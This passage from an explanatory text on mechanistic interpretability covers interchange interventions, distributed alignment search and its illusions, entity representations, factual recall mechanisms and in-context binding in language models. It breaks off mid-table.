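The network matches the algorithm in three of four swaps, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 75 percent. None of the algorithm's answers in the table is the original answer to either prompt, so a swap that only copied the source's answer into the base run would score zero.

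In a real network, a variable is usually spread across many of the numbers in an activation, so the researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function φ that transforms the activation so that each variable has its own coordinates. The swap applies φ to the source and base activations, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses a rotation for φ. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the model's weights, to maximize the number of swaps that give the algorithm's answers. When the variable has a single coordinate, a DAS swap is the same as patching along one direction. As with a trained probe, some of DAS's success may come from the fitting itself.

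### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can give the predicted answer without touching the part of the network that normally produces it. Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also copies the input, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is zero for every input but would affect the output if it were changed. Swapping activations from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives the following results.

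| Direction of the swap | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and base activations differ by 4/√2 along it, so the patching formula adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected unit, and the dormant unit turns it into a change in output. The swap succeeds perfectly even though h₃ never changes.

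Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 signals whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention in later layers uses this signal to copy the other name, while the feed-forward block in layer 8 had no significant role in that earlier analysis. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the signal both in that block and in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage of the gap between the two names' scores that each patch removed. At 0 percent, the patch has no effect, and above 100 percent, the wrong name scores higher on average.

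| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward block (%) | Residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the block, the disconnected part of an activation is the part that the output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect the three main name-copying attention heads. Removing the disconnected part from the patch eliminates most of the effect in the block, and replacing the whole activation eliminates the effect. The effect in the residual stream remains after either change. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching in the residual stream.

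Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to h₃ in the small network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

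That calculation depends on not rescaling the shorter vector. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But rescaling brings the output back to 5. It does the same for the mixed direction, because only one line in this small network affects the output, and both directions, once shortened, lie along it. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in GPT-2.

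Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They add that the gap between the right and wrong names can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of half the original gap still matters, because several components may share the signal and three such reductions together would flip the answer.

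In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only return the source's answer. This is a serious flaw, because such a direction need not represent a location. The flaw does not affect the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no information about names, so a successful swap in this block is poor evidence that the block represents the names' order.

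### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation can only turn the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function. They proved that an alignment map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy then exists for any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
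- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can compute the value each variable should have. Because every output is reachable, the map can also send each swapped combination of values to an activation that gives the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

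The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by training reversible neural networks as maps. One task was to decide whether the objects within each of two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Even on a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy in aligning the network with an algorithm that first compares the objects in each pair. They also aligned Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for the names task, and reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only once the model had finished training.

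The experiments go beyond the theorem, since untrained models don't solve the task. In practice, though, none of the maps did better than about 50 percent on an algorithm that copies the first object, and maps for the names task failed on names absent from training.

A linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find variables that the network never computes. Probes have the same trade-off between power and memorisation, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for resolving it.

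*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem and argues that the missing requirement is generalisation. Even a contrived map gives control over the network, so in a minimal sense the network implements the algorithm. But an explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child who solves the pair-comparison task with shapes and faces by judging sameness should be able to solve it the same way with arrows. Failure on arrows would suggest that the child had never represented sameness in general. By this standard, Sutter and colleagues' maps for the names task explain little, because they fail on new names.

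### False successes with linear maps

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the theorem, but false successes can still occur. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in Pythia-1b for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

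The trick resembles the mixed direction in the three-unit network. One direction separates masculine from feminine subjects, another affects the verb, and the map connects them. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, since a model may use both for other purposes. The swap also happened in the residual stream, so patching there is not a sufficient safeguard.

The same thing can happen with a plausible rule. One hypothesis was that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one. However, removing the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The model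 hardly needs these dimensions to add, unless other components compensate for their loss.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that a swap can also create an activation the model never produces by itself. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found such shifts with several common methods, including DAS. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that ordinary text does not.

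In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this misleads by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' answers did not change. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off during interventions to see whether the interventions' success depended on them. On a task with "he" and "she", when DAS was trained with easily visible pathways in place, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Optimisation apparently finds such shortcuts readily when they exist.

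Such pathways seem to be much rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on later units being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one task, subject–verb agreement, when DAS had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss a pathway whose units each stay within their normal range.

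Some studies check that edited activations look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations in Gemma 3 kept between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length after its interventions, within the natural variation between trials. The interventions shifted activations similarly at every token position tested but affected the output at only one, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect. But an edit that leaves activations looking normal can still work through a hidden pathway. On the "he" and "she" task, Liu and Chen found that successful edits through planted pathways tended to stay closer to natural activations than other successful edits did.

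### What a convincing intervention includes

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents the country in the champagne prompt, because swapping France for Japan along it turns "Paris" into "Tokyo". Changing the activation by the same length in a random direction should not have this effect. Most random directions do very little, so this control is easy to pass. Harder controls use directions with high variance, like those in Dawes and colleagues' tree experiment, or directions for an unrelated concept.

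The edit should also leave unrelated outputs unchanged. If the prompt says Anna is holding a red cup, the model should still give the cup's colour as red after the swap. This control can detect an edit that does general damage or carries over too much of the source text.

The researcher should fit the direction on some countries and test it on others, with new wording. An edit that works only for the countries used in fitting could merely encode memorised answers. The alignment map should be as simple as the hypothesis allows, with its form fixed in advance. The researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model, and to a rule the model cannot be following, to measure how much success the fitting can produce on its own.

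Even a swap that passes all these controls may have more than one explanation. The model could use France to look up its capital, or it could add a French component to a capital-city component, as in the two-number example. Both explanations predict "Tokyo" after the swap, but their predictions can differ depending on the layer where the swap is made. If one layer looks up the capital, swapping the country after that layer should not change the answer. If the model adds the two components, the swap should still work just before the unembedding.

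## Assembling an entity and retrieving its facts

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a language model has to identify a person from two tokens and then retrieve one of many facts about him. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately, although the second depends on the first.

### Telling entities apart

Names and entities don't correspond one to one. If a model represents entities as well as names, its activations should be similar across mentions of the same entity, even when the wording differs, and should differ between mentions of different entities, even when the wording is the same.

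In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, using about 160,000 English sentences with labelled mentions. They took the activation at the last token of each mention. The activation at "Jordan" cannot reflect the words after it, so they gave the model every sentence twice in a row and used the second occurrence. Their scores therefore reflect what a model can work out with the whole sentence available, which may be more than it can work out when it first reads a name.

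For each entity, a cluster was formed around the average of its activations and compared with the entity's true mentions. Suppose the cluster for Barack Obama contains ten activations, eight of which come from his sixteen mentions. Its purity is 8/10 and its inverse purity is 8/16. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62, where 1 would be perfect separation.

In spaces with many dimensions, this measure gives nearly perfect scores even to random vectors. This is probably because each vector is included in its own entity's average and is almost perpendicular to all the other vectors, which automatically makes that average the closest. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced all activations to 20 dimensions, where random vectors score close to zero. Llama-2 7B still reached an F1 of 0.90, only 3 percent below its score with all 4,096 dimensions.

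They then summarised F1 over increasingly ambiguous names, and over entities with increasingly dissimilar names:

| Source of difficulty | Best layer, all five models | Llama-2 7B, layer 0 | Llama-2 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name, several entities | about 0.8–0.9 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| One entity, several names | about 0.66–0.8 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

At layer 0, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, but by layer 8 they are clearly separated. Entities that go by very dissimilar names remain difficult. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5.

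Some of the separation could come from the reduction to 20 dimensions, because the method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to choose directions that keep entities apart. The random vectors do not control for this, since Sakata and colleagues generated them directly in 20 dimensions. But the reduction cannot explain everything, because layers 16 and 32 of Llama-2 7B went through it too and separated entities with several names less well than layer 8 did.

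The evidence that models use this separation is weaker. Llama-2 7B gave its most common answer to prompts such as "[name] was founded in" 71 percent of the time for organisations whose names resemble each other, and 39 percent of the time for organisations with dissimilar names. Unusual names may also be rare in training text, which could cause both the poor separation and the inconsistent answers. Sakata and colleagues also inserted the activation of a mention, such as "San Diego", into a question asking which of two entities it referred to. Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best activations came from layer 4, where they may still encode the word "Diego" itself.

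### Regenerating a name from one activation

Sakata and colleagues' main analysis, like many studies, uses the last token to represent the whole entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name can be recovered from that token's activation. They saved the activation while a model processed a sentence, then inserted it into a new run in place of a word vector. They placed a second vector next to it, trained to make the model write out the name. They trained one such vector per layer and did not change the model's weights. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model generated exactly the original name.

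The models came from the Pythia and Phi families and had up to about 7 billion parameters. In the test data, 87 percent of names had at least two tokens, and the median length was three tokens. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new instruction vectors to regenerate random three-token sequences from the same texts.

| What the model had to regenerate | From the activation alone (%) | With the original text also available (%) |
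|---|---|---|
| Names | 65 | 93 |
| Random three-token sequences | 9 | 19 |

These are the best results for each condition. Middle layers worked best for names, and a name's frequency in typical training text mattered more than its length. Wrong outputs were usually close in meaning to the original. The test also marks some correct outputs as wrong, such as "New York City" when the text had "NYC".

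The model needs the surrounding text to spell out many names, so the last token generally doesn't store the full spelling. It seems to hold enough to identify a familiar name, which the model's weights can then spell out. The low score for random sequences shows that activations don't simply record the last three tokens. However, random sequences are much less familiar than names, so this control can't show that the mechanism is specific to entities. Common phrases such as "on the other hand" would be a stricter control, and Morand and colleagues say the mechanism may also apply to other meaningful units.

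An activation may also indicate whether the model has facts to retrieve about an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. They found directions in the activations that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity. The model has no stored facts about an invented person, so anything it gets right about that person must come from the current text.

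### Three steps from name to fact

The standard account of how models retrieve stored facts comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their account goes as follows:

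1. Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the early feed-forward blocks add attributes of the person there, such as basketball and Chicago.
2. Information about the relation, "plays the sport", moves to the final position, "of".
3. In later layers, attention at "of" extracts the attribute that fits the relation, basketball, from the position of "Jordan".

The attributes in step 1 have to be general because the activation at "Jordan" cannot depend on the word "sport", which comes later in the prompt.

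To see what that activation contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, the tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose with depth to nearly 50 percent. In the initial word vectors, it averaged only 19.3 percent in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J, even for the highest-scoring token of each name. When they switched off feed-forward blocks and attention in turn, they found that the early feed-forward blocks were the main source of the added attributes.

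This share measures association rather than knowledge. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 comes from an intervention called attention knockout. Attention gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information passes directly between the two positions at that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens, or to the rest of the prompt, over 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.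 The order across layers was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

Attention consists of many heads, each with its own weights and matrix for transforming what it copies. Geva and colleagues found that heads or whole attention layers extracted the attribute in about 70 percent of predictions, so even in these two models the account does not cover about 30 percent of cases.

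### Recall by several paths

Later work has revised the account of where the facts are and how many components retrieve them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more than feed-forward blocks in Qwen-based models. Step 1 may therefore differ between model families.

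The title of *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) refers to "additive mechanisms" behind factual recall, which would change step 3. Nanda's parallel explanation of the champagne prompt is an account of this kind. For the Jordan prompt, one component could raise the scores of everything associated with Jordan, and another those of all sports. With invented numbers:

| Possible answer | Added because of "Jordan" | Added because of "sport" | Total |
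|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chicago | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Basketball wins although neither component has singled it out.

A study from Anthropic shows in more detail how spread out a fact is. A feed-forward block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which multiplies one fixed vector by its current activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers had long considered neurons hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to unrelated texts. In the companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead used the J-lens to examine what each neuron adds. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

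One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A single neuron can still contribute to more than one fact, as the "John" neuron does.

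Shone and Dunlap found that facts reach the output through several paths. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A single lookup is therefore unlikely to explain recall in general. The finding fits the additive account, in which the right answer can still score highest after one contribution is lost.

The readings depend on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions add noise to the lens's averaged Jacobians, and they describe a version that mostly discards the worst positions.

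Evidence from other methods also favours neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traced how neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B connect to the rest of the network. Most had a single or clearly dominant function, though some had mixed functions. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still involve only a small fraction of them at any one time.

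### One linear map per relation

However many components take part, their combined effect could still be simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map per relation can replace everything the model does between an enriched subject and its answer. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". For the relation "plays the instrument", they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

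o ≈ W s + b

and such that the same W and b also work for other musicians. They called this a linear relational embedding. Strictly speaking, the map is affine, which means linear plus a constant.

They did not fit W to the right answers. Like the J-lens, their method averages Jacobians, but only over prompts that express the relation, one for each of eight example subjects:

W = average of ∂o/∂s

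b = average of (o − (∂o/∂s) s)

In practice W underestimated the size of the changes, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied it by a constant greater than 1, which they chose once for each model.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested maps from subject to object representations, one per relation, on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. A map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the full model. Faithfulness exceeded 60 percent for almost half of the relations. Several simpler methods did worse on average, including the logit lens and adding one fixed vector to every subject. The maps also did poorly when applied to the initial word vectors, before the early layers had added information about the subject, so the name alone doesn't explain their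 success.

For some relations, the maps failed even though the model could answer correctly. None of the linear methods exceeded 6 percent faithfulness for the relation between a company and its chief executive, and the relation between a tool and the task it performs was also difficult. Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that one reason may be that a company and its chief executive rarely appear together in text. Researchers are still studying which relations have such a map, for instance in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

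### A stored relation or a local approximation

A Jacobian gives a good linear approximation to any smooth function near the point where it is computed, so a good local approximation proves nothing about how a model stores relations. For example, the function o = s² has a slope of 6 at s = 3, and its linear approximation there is 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 this gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but at s = 0 it gives −9 instead of 0. If each musician needed a different approximation, averaging the approximations for eight musicians would not help with a ninth.

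When faithfulness on new subjects is high for a relation, it rules out this purely local explanation, because the model's computation is close to a single affine map over the range of subjects tested. The model still may not contain the matrix W. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the combined effect of many layers on a particular kind of prompt, and very different arrangements of components can have the same combined effect.

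Attention could produce this near-linearity without a separate store of relations. If a head's attention weights stay fixed, its output is a linear function of the activations it copies, apart from the rescaling that precedes each layer. If the words "plays the instrument" make several heads attend to the subject with roughly the same weights for every musician, the heads' matrices add up to roughly one linear map, even though no single head represents the relation. This explanation would fit both the extraction step that Geva and colleagues describe and recall by several paths.

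Hernandez and colleagues also tested the maps by intervention. To turn Miles Davis from a trumpeter into a guitarist, they took the final activation o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and solved for the change in the subject:

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

The paper uses an approximate inverse of W that ignores the directions in which W has little effect. An edit counted as successful if the model's top prediction became "guitar", and the paper reports that such edits can control the output. This shows that later layers use the directions the map identifies. Determining whether the edit leaves Miles Davis's birthplace unchanged would require checking other relations after the same edit.

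The main tests count only the first token of each answer, so a map could get "New" right without distinguishing New York from New Orleans. Morand and colleagues address part of this problem by using linear maps from a subject's activation to that of a related entity, from which they could generate the related entity's name. Similar maps may lead from a concept to its parent, but a map for an ordinary factual relation doesn't show how categories nest.

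### How the components develop during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components behind recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They compared 40 snapshots, taken after 20 billion to 838 billion tokens of training text, with the final model, which had processed about 2.7 trillion tokens. The test facts covered ten relations. The answers were people's names for three relations and things such as places, languages and sports for the other seven.

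For every token in a test sentence, they traced the model's prediction backwards and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set threshold. They then assigned each attention head or feed-forward block to the broadest role it qualified for:

| Role | The component contributes to | Attention heads in first snapshot | Attention heads at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | tokens throughout the sentences | 94 | 233 |
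| Entity | the subject and answer tokens | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | the answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | the answer to one fact | 11 | 99 |

The counts for the entity role come from subtracting the counts for the other three roles from the reported totals of 113 and 423 heads. Any head that also helps with ordinary words counts as general, so the entity counts don't show that the model lacks components for entities.

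Specialised heads became more common as training went on, and many changed roles. Heads often switched between the fact-answer role and inactivity, while general heads and feed-forward blocks were more stable. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less than those in early and late layers. The model first reached 80 percent accuracy on the location group after about 104 billion tokens and on the name group after about 293 billion. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the name group's delay to the larger number of prominent people in the training text, which makes it harder to rank the right one first.

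Fact-answer heads had the highest turnover. Between the last snapshot and the final model, the overlap was only 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the heads with this role in either version had it in both. Two features of the study may exaggerate this turnover. More than two-thirds of the training happened between those two versions. Also, a head can qualify for the fact-answer role on a single fact, while it counts as general only if its average contribution over all the facts is high enough. If the answer is one token long, a connection that barely crosses the threshold can move a head into or out of the fact-answer role.

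Hakimi and colleagues describe the development from general to specialised heads during training as hierarchical learning. This order of development doesn't imply that general heads act before specialised ones when the trained model answers a question.

### Sequence and parallel recall

Three findings are good evidence that a model assembles the entity before it retrieves the answer. In the models Sakata and colleagues studied, entities were easiest to tell apart about a fifth of the way through the network. The attention knockout experiments showed that information from the subject reaches the final position mainly in the middle and upper layers. Linear relational embeddings worked much better on enriched subject representations than on raw word vectors, as we would expect if recall depends on the earlier enrichment.

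The model seems to develop the entity and the relation separately, at different token positions, and join them later. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the enrichment at "Jordan" cannot depend on the word "sport", which comes later, and information about the relation reaches "of" before information about the subject does. The relation is therefore not the second step in a chain from entity to relation to answer.

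It is less clear how the model combines the subject and relation information. The neuron results support parallel contributions, while the three-step account describes a query that selects one attribute. Both can be true, since several heads could each extract the attribute while other components raise the scores of all sports. Attention knockout could help distinguish the two accounts if researchers recorded the model's wrong answers. If attention to "Jordan" is blocked, additive recall predicts that the model will still favour sports, but not basketball in particular. Geva and colleagues mainly measured the probability of the right answer, which should fall under either account.

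## Linking entities described in the text

A model can recall the capital of France from its weights, which store facts learned in training. A prompt can also state facts that are true only within it, such as "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo." The weights were fixed before anyone wrote these sentences, so a model that answers "Where does Bob live?" from the prompt must hold the link between Bob and Oslo in its activations.

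### The binding problem

The simplest way to represent a text in one vector is to add up the vectors of its words. Suppose the text is "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo." and Ann is (1, 0), Bob is (1, 1), Rome is (2, 1) and Oslo is (1, 3). We can ignore "lives in" because it occurs in both sentences. The other four vectors add up to (5, 5). "Ann lives in Oslo. Bob lives in Rome." has the same words and therefore the same sum. The sum preserves which people and cities the text mentions but loses who lives where. Keeping track of such links is known as the binding problem.

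A transformer doesn't have to add everything up, because it keeps a separate vector for each token position. It still needs some way to link Oslo to Bob. It could use the distance between the two words, or it could mark their activations as belonging together.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argued for marks. On their account, the model adds a tag, called a binding identifier, to both members of a pair:

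activation at the k-th person = f(person) + p(k)

activation at the k-th place = g(place) + q(k)

The tags p(k) and q(k) depend on which pair they belong to, but not on the names in that pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the place whose tag matches his.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA 30B, with prompts that place each person in the capital of a named country, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Averaging over many prompts cancels out the names and leaves the difference between the tags, q(2) − q(1). Adding this difference to the first country's representation and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags without changing the names. The model should then put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often it still gave the original answers.

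| Edit | Question about first person (%) | Question about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the places' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of tags makes the original pairs match again, and the model gives its original answers. General damage to the activations could not produce this result.

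Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information that attention uses, so that the two people appeared to have traded places in the text. The answers hardly changed, so the link doesn't depend on the distance between the words. The tags worked across tasks too. In prompts with three pairs, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88 percent for tags from the capitals task itself and 31 percent for random vectors.

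One exception to this account is a multiple-choice task, in which the model Tulu 13B stored each option's letter directly with the option, without a tag. The main experiments also used only two or three pairs at a time.

### Longer lists

A tag that does not depend on the names is in effect a number for the pair. Several later studies therefore described retrieval as positional, meaning that the model identifies which pair the question concerns, here the second, and retrieves the answer from that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this on lists of up to 20 groups, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found two further mechanisms. The lexical mechanism retrieves the answer from the group that contains the name "Bob". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer, obtained in an earlier step, to the answer itself, "Oslo".

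The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions like "Who lives in Oslo?" The activation at "Bob" can't contain anything about "Oslo", which comes later, so a search for a person marked with Oslo would find nothing. But the activation at "Oslo" can hold a pointer back to "Bob".

In an ordinary run all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the activation at the last token from one text into another, just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Their design works like this with cities:

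- Base: "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo, Carl lives in Lima, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Dan live?"
- Source: "Bob lives in Rome, Ann lives in Lima, Carl lives in Oslo, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Ann live?"

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | Oslo |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Rome |
| Reflexive | pointer to "Lima" | Lima |
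| None | nothing | Cairo |

"Lima" is also the source's own answer, so the patch might simply copy a finished answer. They checked this with source answers that did not occur in the base text. The model did not produce these answers when the patch was at the usual layer, but it did when the patch was one layer later. So at the usual layer the patch carries a pointer, which the model cannot resolve if its target is missing from the base text.

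Longer lists should affect the mechanisms differently. Finding a name or following a pointer involves no counting, so the number of groups should matter little. A positional mechanism has to distinguish more positions in a longer list. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position. In two models tested on every length from 3 to 20, results for the middle positions got worse as the list grew.

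Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the score of each group i as a sum of three terms:

score(i) = bell curve centred on the positional group + bonus if i is the lexical group + bonus if i is the reflexive group

The bell curve can be wider in the middle of the list. The formula was fitted to Gemma 2 2B's answers after patches on 20-group lists, and its predicted probabilities were compared with the model's on combinations left out of the fitting. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of probabilities match exactly.

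| Formula | Answer comes first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Using exact position alone did worse than treating all groups alike. The reflexive term matters most when the answer comes first in its group, as expected from the direction of attention. The high similarity applies to averages over 150 patches for each combination of positions, so the formula may predict individual answers less well.

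The failures in the middle also fit measured limits on recall. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs open models with up to 12 billion parameters could handle before recall fell halfway to chance. The median was 3 for models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for those with newer recipes, so two or three pairs were already close to the limit for many models with the older recipes.

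### Structures as sums of products

Adding tags to word vectors links entities only while the tagged words stay at separate positions. If a model adds all four tagged vectors together, the sum is the same whichever city has which tag, and the binding problem returns. To represent both residences in a single activation, the model needs an operation other than addition.

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, use multiplication. They describe a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In the example, the cities can be the fillers and the people whose homes they are can be the roles. The outer product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

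M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

With the vectors from before, this gives:

| Table | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
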